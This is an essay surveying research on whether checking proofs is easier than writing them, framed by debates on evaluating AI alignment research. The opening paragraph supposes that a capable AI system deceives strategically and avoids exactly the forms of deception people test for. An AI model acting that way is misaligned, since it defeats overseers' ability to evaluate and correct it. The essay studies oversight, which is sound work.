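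Wentworth's argument about AI needs only one property that is both essential to survival and hard to check. His candidates include whether a system is strategically deceiving people and whether it will build another AI. A commenter replied that deception takes many forms, and that people can get evidence about whether a system is dangerous by testing for some of them. This reply is reasonable if the testable forms tend to occur with the untestable ones, but Wentworth's conclusion is stronger if a capable system would avoid exactly the forms that people test for.

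The comparison can also change with the size of the task. One programmer in the discussion said that when a colleague does the next step of his work, he would rather have done it himself. When the colleague completes a whole piece of code, the programmer can review it much faster than he could have written it. But unless he knows the plan for the whole project, he often can't tell whether it was the right feature to build. A person could therefore be good at checking an AI system's code but poor at judging whether it should have been written.

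### Research without experiments

Wentworth has also argued that most real-world problems fall outside NP. For example, he can't write down a test that would identify the refrigerator that best fits his long-term values. A commenter objected that this isn't a hard problem in the complexity-theory sense, because it isn't a formal problem. People can describe a procedure for solving many formal problems outside NP, even though it would take far too long to run, but nobody can describe one for choosing the refrigerator, so more computing power wouldn't help.

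The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a related distinction in an essay from his 2025 series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, which asks how well people could evaluate alignment research done by AI systems that match top human experts. He sorts research by how people judge it. The easiest kind to evaluate has a measure that either improves or doesn't, such as how accurately a language model predicts text. Ordinary science is harder because people also have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. He thinks they can do this fairly well because they can run further experiments and check the mathematics. The hardest kind is conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking about the arguments and discussing them. His examples are philosophy, forecasting the long-term future and some political debates.

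Carlsmith bases this ranking on the historical record. Physicists and biologists have made clear progress and agree about much of it, while disagreements in philosophy tend to last. Alignment research includes both kinds of work. Measuring how often a model deceives its users is largely experimental, but deciding whether an overall safety plan is sound is partly conceptual. Work can also change category over time. Early proposals for scalable oversight were conceptual at first, and researchers later found ways to test them on real models.

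The record is good evidence that people often judge conceptual work unreliably, but weaker evidence about whether checking is easier than producing. A philosopher might need years to develop an argument that a colleague can refute in an afternoon. Lasting disagreement might also mean that nobody has yet produced a convincing argument for either side.

Alignment researchers still disagree about basic questions. gustaf's *Transcript* (2026) records a public debate held that August. It begins with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, saying that aligning superhuman AI is probably beyond current human institutions. Geoffrey Irving, who works on scalable oversight, signals strong disagreement. Both have years of experience in the field, so lack of expertise alone can't explain why they disagree.

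Carlsmith considers the reply that people already evaluate one another's alignment research, so they should be able to evaluate AI research of the same quality. He answers that people often have evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to get the right answer, and may have less of it about an AI system. This resembles the point about good faith in the 2022 discussion. He suggests automating experimental alignment research first and using it to test and improve how people evaluate the rest. He is cautiously optimistic that this first stage won't require major conceptual advances that experiments can't test.

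In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its weaker performance on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. This fits Wei's prediction that AI will improve fastest where checking is easy.

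But Kapoor and colleagues describe a gap in what AI can produce, and their result provides little evidence about the limits of human checkers. The experts recognized that these papers were not good enough. Papers of mixed quality would be a harder test, because the experts would have to tell sound research from research that was convincing but unsound.

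## The case that checking an argument takes much of the skill of making one

Wentworth's examples are mostly large or complicated things, such as a contractor's code. Annie and John Selden study student proofs that are only a few lines long. They think even these are hard to check without much of the knowledge needed to write them, because a written proof omits most of the reasoning and the reader has to supply it.

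### What a reader does when checking a proof

Selden and Selden describe validating a proof as reading with frequent stops to do mathematics. The reader recalls what a term means, or looks up a theorem the author used and checks that it applies. If a step doesn't obviously follow, the reader supplies the missing reason, and proves that reason if it isn't obvious either. The reader also compares the argument's structure with the theorem to make sure the author hasn't proved a different one. This work is often much longer than the proof.

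Readers do some of this checking almost without noticing. Suppose an author has to prove something about every number x and writes "Let x be a number". Then x must not have appeared earlier in the proof or depend on anything that did. Selden and Selden think most mathematicians take this in without consciously asking about it, and look closely only if something seems wrong. But the reader still has to agree to each step. Someone who moves on from a line without testing it has made an error in checking, even if the line is correct.

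Selden and Selden conclude that constructing a proof and checking one each require the other. A writer checks parts of the proof along the way and usually finishes by checking the whole. A reader has to construct subproofs, because authors write for an idealized reader and real readers know different things.

Writers check their own work, which is a reason to expect good provers to be good checkers. It doesn't follow that good checkers can prove theorems, because the steps a reader has to prove may be far smaller than the whole proof, depending on how much the author has written out.

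Selden and Selden concede that constructing a proof generally requires more diverse ideas to come to mind at the "right time". A reader can go through a proof from the first line to the last, perhaps several times, but a writer often has to work out the beginning and the end before the middle, and may find the parts in a very different order from the finished text. A reader therefore needs to know what a field's definitions and theorems mean and how they connect (conceptual knowledge), but has less need to know which approach to try (strategic knowledge).

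### A proof of the wrong theorem

Selden and Selden asked students to judge four arguments for one theorem: for any positive whole number n, if n² is divisible by 3, then n is divisible by 3. Other students had written the arguments for a take-home test. The one labelled (d) goes as follows, slightly reworded:

1. Take a positive whole number n whose square is a multiple of 3.
2. Then n = 3m, where m is a positive whole number.
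3. So n² = (3m)² = 9m² = 3(3m²).
4. This is 3m times 3m, which shows that m is a multiple of 3.

Line 1 is a good way to begin, and every equation in line 3 is correct. The end of line 4 is wrong, since n could be 6, which makes m equal to 2. But the student probably meant to write n² instead of m, and a generous reader will correct the slip. After that, checking the algebra will turn up no other errors.

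The serious fault is in line 2. If n² is a multiple of 3, then n² = 3m for some whole number m. The student wrote n = 3m instead, which assumes what they had to prove. The remaining lines show that if n is a multiple of 3, then n² is too, which is the converse of the theorem and does not prove it.

Trying numbers won't expose this fault, because the theorem is true and line 2 holds every time. If n² is 36, then n is 6, and if n² is 81, then n is 9, both multiples of 3. A better test is to replace 3 with 4. If line 2 followed from the meaning of "multiple" alone, the same step would work for 4, but 36 is a multiple of 4 and 6 is not. So the step needs some fact about 3 that doesn't hold for 4, such as that 3 is prime, and the student never gives one.

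Argument (b) is a proof of the theorem. It starts by supposing that n is not a multiple of 3, so that n has the form 3k + 1 or 3k + 2. The two possible squares are:

- (3k + 1)² = 9k² + 6k + 1 = 3(3k² + 2k) + 1
- (3k + 2)² = 9k² + 12k + 4 = 3(3k² + 4k + 1) + 1

Either way, n² is one more than a multiple of 3, so it isn't a multiple of 3. Therefore n² can be a multiple of 3 only if n is.

To check this, a reader has to know why the writer may start by denying the conclusion, see that the two cases cover every possibility, and multiply out the brackets. The writer also had to think of starting that way and of sorting numbers by their remainders. The student took 3k to be positive, so the cases start at 4 and 5 and leave out n = 1 and n = 2. The gap is easy to fill, since their squares, 1 and 4, are not multiples of 3, but a reader can miss it, and Selden and Selden's line-by-line commentary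 contains the same slip.

A reader can reject (d) without having had the idea behind (b), as one student did when prompted to look again. The student, whom Selden and Selden call KC, had tried and failed to prove the theorem earlier in her interview. She first took (d) for a proof. The interviewer kept asking questions without revealing the answer, and after 30 seconds of silence KC said she no longer thought (d) was a proof. She then traced the problem to the start, where the author should have written n² = 3m. Another student accepted (d) in her final judgement and found it the easiest of the four to understand.

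### Matching an argument to its theorem

Most of the errors students noticed were local, such as incorrect notation, rather than faults in the structure of an argument. Selden and Selden (1995) had already argued in *Unpacking the Logic of Mathematical Statements* that people who can't see the logical structure of a theorem can't reliably check its proofs.

Their argument uses the proof framework, which is the outline that a theorem's logical form gives to its proof. For the divisibility theorem, one framework begins by supposing that n² is a multiple of 3 and ends by concluding that n is a multiple of 3. Someone could write this outline without knowing what "multiple" means. But a reader without a suitable framework in mind can't tell whether an argument proves the theorem or something else.

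One of their students, for example, wanted to show that the product of two functions f and g was increasing, given that f, g and their derivatives were all negative. He thought it was enough to show that the product was positive. It is positive, since two negative numbers multiply to a positive one, but this doesn't show that it is increasing. He needed to show that the derivative of the product, f′g + fg′, is positive.

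The argument then has three steps. A reliable checker can recognize which framework suits a theorem. Frameworks are short, so anyone who can recognize a suitable one can write one, by trial and error if necessary. Anyone who can write one can recover the theorem's exact logical form, for example by expanding "differentiable functions are continuous" into "for every function f, if f is differentiable, then f is continuous". So people who can't reliably expand statements this way can't reliably check proofs.

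Selden and Selden tested whether 61 students in courses that introduce proof could expand informal mathematical statements into formal logic. The students succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on simplified calculus statements and 5% of attempts on statements from real textbooks. Selden and Selden inferred that these students would also be poor at checking proofs, but the study didn't measure this.

Someone who can recognize a proof's framework can write one by testing candidates, but only because frameworks are short. The middle of a proof is usually much harder to find this way. The argument therefore gives good reason to think that a reliable checker could write a proof's outline, but not that they could write the whole proof.

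### Steps that are true but do not follow

An argument with the right outline can still fail at a step whose conclusion is true. A student might argue that the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … eventually exceeds any number because every term is positive, so the total keeps rising. Both the reason and the conclusion are true, but the student has relied on an unstated rule that a total which keeps rising must eventually exceed every number. That rule is false, because the total 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … also keeps rising but never reaches 1.

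The unstated rule is the step's warrant. Weber's *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* describes a proposal he and Lara Alcock made in 2005 for how readers should handle warrants. The reader has to work out which earlier statements support the new one and which general principle connects them. If the author hasn't stated the principle, the reader must infer it, then judge whether it is valid and whether other mathematicians would accept it.

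Rejecting the student's argument takes the ability to state the rule and think of a sum for which it fails. Repairing the argument takes another idea, such as grouping the terms. The sum 1/3 + 1/4 is more than 1/2, and so is the sum of the next four terms, and of the next eight, so the total keeps growing by more than 1/2. Many readers could see that the original step is unjustified but never think of this grouping.

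In 2005 Alcock and Weber also gave 13 undergraduate mathematics students a flawed proof in real analysis, the theory behind calculus. Weber reports that six rejected it, but only two of them for a legitimate mathematical reason. If the study had recorded only verdicts, all six would have looked like successful checkers. Most of the students, he says, did not infer and check warrants, the reasons why one step follows from others. With one proof and 13 students, the study can't establish how common this is.

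### How mathematicians check

Weber then watched eight research mathematicians check proofs while thinking aloud. They read the four arguments from Selden and Selden's study, followed by up to four harder ones at the level of an advanced undergraduate course. All the arguments were in number theory, and none of the mathematicians did research in that field. All eight rejected (d), and one remarked on reaching the false start that the author was "assuming the conclusion".

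Seven of the eight usually settled what kind of proof they were reading, such as a proof by contradiction, before they judged its individual lines. Across all the arguments, there were 225 occasions on which a mathematician read a statement that needed judging:

| What the mathematician did | Occasions |
|---|---|
| Accepted the statement at once, without comment | 122 |
| Rejected it | 20 |
| Could not decide | 6 |
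| Hesitated, then accepted it after building a subproof | 15 |
| Hesitated, then accepted it for an informal reason | 33 |
| Hesitated, then accepted it after looking only at examples | 19 |
| Hesitated, then accepted it in some other way | 10 |

One of the harder arguments includes the claim that a number which leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4 can't be a perfect square. One mathematician proved this with a subproof: such a number is odd, so it could only be the square of an odd number, but (2k + 1)² = 4(k² + k) + 1, which leaves remainder 1. Another squared 5, 6, 7 and 8, saw only the remainders 0 and 1, tried 24 as well, and was satisfied, although this pattern would not pass as a proof.

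These mathematicians built subproofs on only 15 of the 225 occasions, which suggests that checking a proof involves much less construction than "each entails the other" might imply. But they may still have needed considerable knowledge, because an expert can make an inference too quickly to report it and accept a line at once. Weber suggests that those who relied on examples either saw how to turn them into a proof or settled for being very confident. In both cases they needed to know when a few examples are good evidence. One mathematician said that in his own field he had "a big bag of examples and counterexamples" and trusted his intuition, while in an unfamiliar field he had to check every step.

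A doctorate in mathematics was not always enough to check an argument. Four of the eight mathematicians couldn't settle whether one step was justified in a harder argument that was valid and published, although one of the four thought the argument was probably valid. They had at most 45 minutes for all the harder arguments, whereas mathematicians can spend weeks on a proof in their own research.

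Mathematicians also rely on trust. Another of Weber's participants said he would probably believe a published proof in a field he didn't know. Four said they were more inclined to assume a dubious step was wrong if a student had written it than if a mathematician had. *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (2011) lists three strategies for reading a proof: appealing to the authority of other mathematicians who have read it, going line by line, and reading in larger modules. A reader who appeals to authority doesn't need to be as competent as the author, but someone else must have checked the proof.

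The sharpest disagreement was over argument (c), in which a student goes directly from n × n = 3x to the claim that 3 divides n. All eight mathematicians knew a theorem that fills the gap, that if a prime number divides a product, it divides at least one of the factors. Five still rejected the argument, two accepted it and one declined to judge, largely because they didn't know whether the student's class had already proved the theorem, and so whether the student could take it for granted. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, also found substantial disagreement among 109 mathematicians about a single calculus argument.

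### Where experts and students look

People who think aloud may leave things out or read differently from usual, so Inglis and Alcock tracked readers' eyes instead. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, 18 first-year mathematics students and 12 mathematicians at Loughborough University in England judged six short arguments, including Selden and Selden's four. The two groups did not differ significantly in how long they took. The students spent 55% of their reading time on formulae and the mathematicians 45%. Both groups spent roughly six minutes on the formulae across the six arguments, but the mathematicians spent longer on the words, which carry most of the logic.

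The mathematicians also moved their eyes between lines about 50% more often, 79 times per argument against 53. Most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines, as we would expect if they were checking why each line follows from the one before.

To test this interpretation, Inglis and Alcock looked closely at one argument that any number one greater than a multiple of 4 must have a prime factor of the same kind. The number 9 is a counterexample, since its only prime factor is 3. All the mathematicians rejected the argument, but only 55% of the students did. Inglis and Alcock counted how often readers looked from a line to the one before it and back. On average, the mathematicians did this 14.9 more times at steps that needed a warrant than at steps that didn't, while the students did it only 5.0 more times. But six of the eight steps needed a warrant, so if these figures are totals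 rather than per-step averages, part of the difference between the groups may come from mathematicians looking back more often at every step.

The eye movements can't show whether a reader found the right warrant. Both groups looked back more where a warrant was needed, so the students may have noticed the gaps but put less effort into filling them. If so, they lacked effort or good habits as well as knowledge, and effort and habits may be easier to teach than knowledge.

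Inglis and Alcock also questioned whether experts skim a proof before reading it closely, as several of Weber's mathematicians said they do. On average, the mathematicians in the eye-tracking study spent half their reading time before first looking at the last line, and the students spent two thirds. A quick skim would have reached it much earlier. Inglis and Alcock suggest that Weber's mathematicians may have been describing how they read to understand a proof, that the arguments may have been too short to need skimming, or that the mathematicians may have been wrong about their own habits. One mathematician in the eye-tracking study said she usually scans a proof first, but her eye movements showed otherwise.

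The mathematicians can check structure without skimming, though. In (d) the structural fault appears in the second line, and a reader who knows what the theorem requires can catch it there. At least one of Weber's mathematicians did look ahead when he saw an argument begin with odd numbers, to make sure that it also covered the even ones. The dispute is therefore about the order in which experts read, and doesn't settle whether they need to understand the structure.

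### The same skills for doing and judging

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning argued that the skills needed to do well in an area are often the same ones needed to judge performance in it, whether one's own or someone else's. In one of their studies, students who were weak at grammar graded other people's grammar less accurately than stronger students did.

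Grammar fits this claim well. Someone who knows that "between you and me" is correct can write the phrase and correct a person who writes "between you and I", and neither task takes much searching. Conceptual knowledge works in much the same way in a proof, where someone who understands the difference between a theorem and its converse can both avoid the mistake in (d) and spot it. But a writer can know this difference and still not think to sort numbers by their remainders, so the writer needs a skill that the checker may lack. Because the claim is qualified by "often", it is also compatible with Leike's example of football spectators, who can read a scoreboard without being able to play.

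### Who should fail at checking, and on which arguments

If the view is right, checkers will fail mainly when they lack the conceptual knowledge an argument relies on, even if they are careful and have plenty of time. These checkers should do best on wrong sums and misused symbols, which they can find without understanding why the argument is supposed to work. They should do worst on arguments like (d), in which almost every line is true but the author has proved the wrong theorem, and on arguments with a plausible but false warrant. Their usual mistake on these should be to accept them. They may also reject sound arguments because they can't fill a gap the author considered obvious.

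If checking an argument takes much of the skill of making one, the same person should check well in one field and badly in another. How well they check should also depend on how the proof is written, since the reader has to supply each reason the author leaves out. Asking a reader to look again should help if they have the relevant knowledge and haven't used it, as seems to have happened with KC, but not if they don't know what the terms mean.

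The view also allows for people who check proofs much better than they write them. They would understand the definitions and see when a step is unjustified, but not know how to begin a proof of their own. If there are many such people, that would support the claim that checking is easier, at least for those who already know the field. It would count against Selden and Selden if people without the relevant concepts could reliably reject convincing but faulty arguments and give the right reasons.

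## Whether students can judge proofs they cannot write

To test whether people can judge proofs they cannot write, a researcher can ask them to prove a theorem and then judge other people's attempts. Selden and Selden had eight students try to prove that n is a multiple of 3 whenever n² is, and then judge arguments (a) to (d). The students were the whole class of an American undergraduate course that introduces proof, and half were training to teach mathematics in secondary schools.

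### Eight students and one theorem

The students were in the fourth or fifth week of the course, and their instructor interviewed each of them for about an hour. They began by explaining the theorem in their own words, trying some examples and attempting a proof. Only two, whom Selden and Selden call BH and ST, proved it. After some time the instructor told the other six they could stop, because the interview was about judging other students' work.

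All eight students had a fact sheet stating that every positive whole number has the form 3n, 3n + 1 or 3n + 2. Argument (b), the valid proof, divides numbers into cases this way. The six students therefore didn't fail for lack of this fact. They may not have thought of using it, or of starting from the assumption that n is not a multiple of 3. Argument (b) gives the reader both ideas, so if checking ever requires less than producing, it should here.

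The students then read the arguments one at a time, thinking aloud, and could say they were unsure. Afterwards they reread all four and, at the end, had to accept or reject each one. Of the 32 judgements, 15 (47%) were correct at the start of the first reading and 18 at the end of it. At the start of the second reading 23 were correct, and by the end 26 were (81%).

| Argument | First judgement | Final judgement |
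|---|---|---|
| (a), faulty | 4 reject, 3 accept, 1 unsure | 5 reject, 3 accept |
| (b), valid | 5 accept, 3 unsure | 8 accept |
| (c), faulty | 4 reject, 1 accept, 3 unsure | 6 reject, 2 accept |
| (d), faulty | 2 reject, 4 accept, 2 unsure | 7 reject, 1 accept |

Argument (a) caused the most trouble in the end. It treats odd and even values of n² separately, which does not help with multiples of 3. It also contains algebra errors, uses n for two different numbers in one equation and never justifies its conclusion. Most of the students spent a long time on the algebra in the odd case without noticing that the conclusion did not depend on it.

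The six students who couldn't prove the theorem ended up judging the arguments for it fairly well. All six accepted (b), and five rejected (d). Even if they made all six of the final mistakes, they would still have rejected 12 of the 18 faulty arguments they read.

### What the scores mean

The final score of 81% is only slightly higher than the 75% a student would have scored by rejecting all four arguments unread, since three of them were faulty. However, all eight students accepted the valid proof, which that strategy would have rejected.

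Balanced accuracy corrects for this, since someone who ignores the arguments scores 50% on average, whether they accept everything, reject everything or toss a coin. By the end, the students had accepted all the valid arguments and 25% of the faulty ones (6 of 24), which gives a balanced accuracy of 87.5%.

Accepting a quarter of faulty arguments is still a high error rate when most of the arguments are faulty. Students accepted an argument in 14 of their final judgments, and 6 of those acceptances were mistakes. If half the arguments had been valid, only one acceptance in five would have been a mistake at the same error rates.

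In their 32 first judgements, the students answered "unsure" 9 times and were right in 15 of the other 23, or 65%. Selden and Selden say that the first judgements were about as good as chance, but a coin toss is a poor comparison because the students had a third option, "unsure", which never counted as correct. If they had settled those 9 judgements by tossing a coin, they would have scored about 61% on average across all 32.

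The students' first judgments were much closer to chance on the three faulty arguments than on the valid one, (b), which nobody rejected. The faulty arguments drew 10 rejections, 8 acceptances and 6 answers of "unsure", about what coin tossing would produce. Before any discussion, then, the students had little ability to detect a bad proof of this theorem.

Some of the final mistakes are also debatable. Two of the six false acceptances were of argument (c), which two of the eight mathematicians in Weber's study also accepted. Excluding (c) leaves the rate at a quarter, since the students accepted (a) or (d) in 4 of 16 judgements.

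Eight students are too few for precise estimates. Even if students like these accepted (b) only 70% of the time, there would be about a 6% chance that all eight would accept it.

These percentages are also hard to compare with the two successful proofs, because a student can make a correct judgement by luck but can't write a proof that way. A stricter test would count a student as able to check only if all four final judgements were right, which a guesser would manage one time in 16. The totals imply that between two and five students passed this test, and two had written a proof, so by this standard checking was between one and two and a half times as common as proving. KC, the student who changed her mind about (d) after a long silence, went from one correct judgement to four and is the clearest case of someone who could check but not prove.

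### What the interviewer contributed

The students improved while talking to their own instructor, who asked questions, explained conventions and encouraged them to keep thinking. The interviewer never told them whether an argument was a proof, and Selden and Selden could not trace KC's insight to any particular remark. But asking a student whether something is "good enough for a proof now" may suggest that it isn't. The study had no comparison group of students who read the arguments twice by themselves, so it can't separate the effect of the questions from that of a second look.

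The interviewer's help could also make a judgement worse. One student, JB, said at first that (a) wasn't a proof, because the equation n² = 9n² made no sense to him. The interviewer suggested that the author might have meant 9m². JB agreed, read on and, after 15 minutes in total, accepted the argument as a proof with its variables renamed. He was the only student who made fewer correct judgements at the end than at the beginning.

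If JB had stopped at the equation, he would have been right for a bad reason, like most of the students who rejected Alcock and Weber's flawed proof. The correction removed his only objection but left the serious faults in place. MM, who accepted (d) as the easiest to understand, correctly rejected (c) because she didn't understand its reasoning. She seems to have judged both by whether she could understand them.

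KC's doubts about (c) had a better basis. She tried to write out the missing step, couldn't, and decided the argument probably wasn't a proof. Her failure to produce the step helped her check the argument. But a reader who uses this method will also reject a sound proof whenever its author has left out a step the reader can't supply.

Only BH and ST, the two students who had proved the theorem, said that (d) showed its converse. This is the best evidence in the study for the view that checking draws on the same skill as proving. But KC noticed that (d) started in the wrong place, so a student could find the fault without describing it as the converse. Since only two students proved the theorem, their success at both tasks could also have another cause. BH, for instance, was taking a number theory course at the time.

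Every student tried to prove the theorem before judging the arguments, and this may also have affected how they read them. BH had made a false start on her own proof and thought she saw the same mistake in (a), remarking that the author was doing it "the way I wanted to". Selden and Selden think she misread the argument because of her own error. The study did not measure how well the students would have judged the arguments without first attempting a proof.

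The study therefore gives some support to both sides. Most of the students who couldn't prove the theorem could eventually tell a valid proof of it from most of the faulty ones, which is hard to explain if checking takes all the skill of proving. But they needed time and prompting, and their first judgements of faulty arguments were poor. The study had only eight participants, but Stylianides, Stylianides and Weber report in *Research on the teaching and learning of proof* that several later studies replicated the poor first judgements with other undergraduates, and that studies of trainee and practising teachers were consistent with them.

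### How rarely students write proofs

There is far more evidence on how well students write proofs than on how well they judge them. In the 1980–81 school year, a University of Chicago project tested 1,520 American high school students in 74 geometry classes that had studied proof writing. In *Geometry Proof Writing*, Senk and Usiskin (1983) call it the first large assessment of its kind in the United States. The students had 35 minutes for six questions, four of which asked for a complete proof. Experienced teachers graded each answer from 0 to 4, and a score of 3 or 4 counted as a correct proof, so a student could get the name of a theorem wrong and still succeed.

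Of the 1,364 students whose results Senk and Usiskin analysed, 380 (28%) wrote no correct proof, although every version of the test included easy ones. Senk later published similar figures for the full sample. According to Cirillo and Hummer (2019), 29% of those students couldn't write a single valid proof, and only 30% reached 75% mastery, or three correct proofs out of four.

The hardest proof on the test was short. B is the midpoint of the line AC, and D is a point as far from B as A is. The student had to prove that the angle at D between the lines to A and C is a right angle. The average score was about 0.8 out of 4. One proof goes as follows:

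1. B is equally far from A, C and D, so the triangles ABD and CBD each have two equal sides.
2. In triangle ABD, the angles at A and D are therefore equal. Call each of them x.
3. In triangle CBD, the angles at C and D are equal for the same reason. Call each of them y.
4. The large triangle ACD has angles x, y and x + y, which add up to 180°.
5. So x + y, the angle at D, is 90°.

A reader who knows two standard facts, one about triangles with equal sides and one about the sum of a triangle's angles, can check every step. The writer has to know the same facts and also see that the line from B to D makes two useful triangles. Many students who scored 0 or 1 could probably have followed this proof, but the project didn't have them judge any proofs.

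*Van Hiele Levels and Achievement in Writing Geometry Proofs* (Senk, 1989) compares students' proof writing with their van Hiele levels, which are stages of geometrical understanding that run from recognizing shapes by their appearance to reasoning about them formally. Among 241 students, proof writing had a correlation of 0.5 with a student's level in the autumn and 0.6 with their level in the spring, where 1 would be a perfect match. A correlation of 0.6 means that differences in level account for about 36% of the variation in proof writing, so many students could understand the geometry better than they write proofs. Those students might be good at checking proofs, but Senk did not test checking.

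### Choosing a proof and writing one

Lulu Healy and Celia Hoyles came closer to measuring both abilities on a large scale. For *A Study of Proof Conceptions in Algebra* (2000), they surveyed 2,459 high-attaining students aged 14 and 15 in England and Wales. One question presented several arguments that the sum of two even numbers is always even. Students chose the argument closest to what they would do themselves, and the one they thought their teacher would give the best mark. They also had to prove a very similar statement, that the sum of two odd numbers is always even.

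Only 22% of the students wrote a complete proof, and another 18% wrote one with some steps missing. They also had to prove a harder statement, that if p and q are odd, then (p + q)(p − q) is a multiple of 4. Only 3% gave a complete proof and 6% a partial one.

The second proof requires only a little more than the first. Two odd numbers can be written as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, and their sum is 2(a + b + 1), which is even. Their difference is 2(a − b), so the product of the sum and the difference is 4(a + b + 1)(a − b), a multiple of 4. Checking this takes some basic algebra and perhaps a minute. Nearly all the students failed to write this proof, but Healy and Hoyles didn't find out how many could have checked it.

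Most of the proofs the students wrote relied on examples, such as 3 + 5 = 8 and 7 + 9 = 16. Yet most students knew that examples can't establish a general statement. This is evidence of a gap between judging and producing proofs, since many students could recognize a weakness in a kind of argument they went on to use.

Researchers can easily miss the gap if they look only at what students write. Stylianides and colleagues cite Healy and Hoyles among the studies showing that students are often convinced by examples, and they count as evidence both the arguments students write and those they approve. In a separate paper, *The role of mode of representation in students' argument constructions*, Stylianides (2015) warns against inferring too much from written work. He cites earlier research in which some students knew that what they had written wasn't a proof, and knew why. A student may list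 examples because they can't think of a better answer.

The students' choices are harder to interpret. They tended to choose algebraic arguments for the best mark, but for their own approach they preferred arguments they found convincing and could follow. A student who picks an argument for its likely mark is predicting what a teacher will like, and may judge by how the argument looks. Choosing the best of several arguments is also easier than judging one by itself, because a student can find the right one by noticing that the others are worse. The percentage of good choices therefore doesn't measure how often students can correctly judge a single proof.

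### What a fair comparison needs

Stylianides also cites a 2002 study by Reiss, Hellmich and Reiss as evidence that students find it easier to evaluate arguments than to construct them. The same study found that students identify invalid arguments more easily than valid ones. Selden and Selden found the opposite: their students eventually accepted every valid argument, but also a quarter of the faulty ones. The two results can both hold because the difficulty of checking depends on which arguments the researcher chooses. Once students have learned that examples aren't enough, an invalid argument that proves the converse in correct algebra is not as easy to reject as one made up only of examples.

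A comparison is fair only if the writing and checking tasks are equally demanding in other respects. Using the same theorem for both comes closest, but the first task can help students with the second or mislead them, as BH's false start seems to have done. One solution is to use two theorems of similar difficulty, with half the students proving the first and judging arguments for the second, and the other half doing the reverse. Researchers could then compare how many students prove each theorem with how many judge arguments for it well. To find out whether an individual can judge what they can't prove, researchers would still need to give that person both tasks on one theorem, ideally some weeks apart.

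To compare how well students check proofs with how well they write them, researchers need to match the theorems used for each. If students checked proofs of easy theorems well and wrote proofs of hard ones poorly, we would learn little about the difference between the two abilities. Matching is hard at present because researchers don't share a common test. Stylianides and colleagues point out that studies of proof writing have few tasks in common. They say it isn't even known how many mathematics students could prove that the product of two odd numbers is odd, which is a basic result.

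The way students give their answers matters too. Stylianides compared the written arguments of high-attaining 14- and 15-year-olds in England with what they said when they presented the same arguments to the class. Of 17 arguments, 6 were proofs as written and 11 were proofs as explained aloud, and none got worse. The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of speaking, because the students had volunteered to present, had already worked on the problem, and in two cases received substantial help from the teacher. Still, if people write proofs in silence but can talk while judging them, checking may seem easier partly because of the talking.

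Scores for checking proofs should be corrected for guessing before they are compared with scores for writing them. Suppose 25% of students can prove a theorem, and students give the right verdict 70% of the time on a test in which half the arguments are valid. If they toss a coin whenever they don't know, they know the answer in 40% of cases and guess correctly in half of the remaining 60%. The gap between checking and writing is then 15 percentage points rather than 45. Asking students to identify the first faulty step would leave less room for guessing, and would have revealed that JB's first rejection of (a) was based on a slip.

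Studies that test the same people on writing and judging proofs don't always show whether they can judge proofs they can't write. *Proof construction and evaluation practices of prospective mathematics educators* reports on 93 first-year and 82 final-year students, who took one exam on writing proofs and another on evaluating them. Final-year students in different departments had significantly different average scores on both exams. Both abilities therefore vary with the course a student takes, but departmental averages can't show whether any student correctly judged a proof they couldn't have written. Matheou Argyrou and Panaoura (2021), in *Young Students’ Ability on Understanding and Constructing Geometric Proofs*, tested younger students before and after they were taught Euclidean geometry, but measured how well they understood and constructed proofs, not how well they checked them.

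Researchers also need to record how long each task takes. Selden and Selden let their students judge the arguments for as long as they liked, but told those who were stuck on the proof that they could give up. JB spent 15 minutes on (a), a quarter of a typical interview, while BH and ST each proved the theorem and judged all four arguments within about an hour. So the study doesn't show that checking was quicker than proving, and some of the other six might have found a proof if they had spent as long on it as they did judging the arguments.

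## Whether writing and checking proofs are one skill or two

Students who write proofs well also tend to judge them well, but the two abilities don't seem to be identical. Neuhaus-Eckhardt, Sommerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Proof comprehension, proof validation, & proof construction*, studied how well 153 undergraduate mathematics students constructed proofs, judged whether proofs were correct and understood proofs. The results best fit a model with two highly related skills, one for constructing proofs and one for both judging and understanding them.

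Whether writing and checking proofs are one skill or two doesn't settle which is easier. If every student scored exactly 30 points higher on a checking test than on a writing test, the two sets of scores would correlate perfectly, even though checking was much easier. The question still matters, because a person can be good at one and poor at the other only if the two skills are separate. In that case, some people may be able to check proofs they couldn't write.

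### Five ways to group three abilities

Researchers can't observe a skill directly, only scores on tasks, which also depend on luck and on the particular questions. Structural equation modelling treats a skill as an unseen quantity that affects scores on several tasks. The researcher specifies which tasks depend on which skill, works out how strongly the tasks should then correlate, and compares this with the actual scores. The University of Zurich's *Structural Equation Modelling* describes the method as a combination of confirmatory factor analysis, which tests assumptions about which scores belong together, and path analysis. Researchers use confirmatory factor analysis to judge how many skills the tasks involve.

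Three abilities can be grouped in five ways. All three can go together, all can be separate, or any one can be separate from the other two. Neuhaus-Eckhardt and colleagues compared five models, ranging from one overall skill to a separate skill for each activity.

A made-up example shows how scores can distinguish such models. Suppose each task has a correlation of 0.7 with the skill it depends on. Two tasks that depend on the same skill will then have a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If writing and checking are one skill, every pair of tasks will have this correlation. If they are separate skills with a correlation of 0.8, a writing task and a checking task will have a correlation of 0.49 × 0.8, or about 0.39.

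The difference between 0.49 and 0.39 is small. With 153 students, a correlation of this size has a standard error of about 0.06, so one pair of tasks could easily give the wrong impression, and researchers have to use models that combine evidence from many pairs. A three-skill model can reproduce any pattern a two-skill model can, so researchers prefer it only if it fits enough better to justify the added complexity. In this case, treating judging and understanding as separate skills did not improve the fit enough.

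Some students can be relatively good at one skill and relatively poor at another even when the two skills are highly correlated. If checking and writing have a correlation of 0.8 and both follow a bell curve, about one student in ten will be in the better half of the group at checking and the worse half at writing. At a correlation of 0.95, about one in twenty will be. These students check better than most of their classmates, but they may still check badly if the whole group does.

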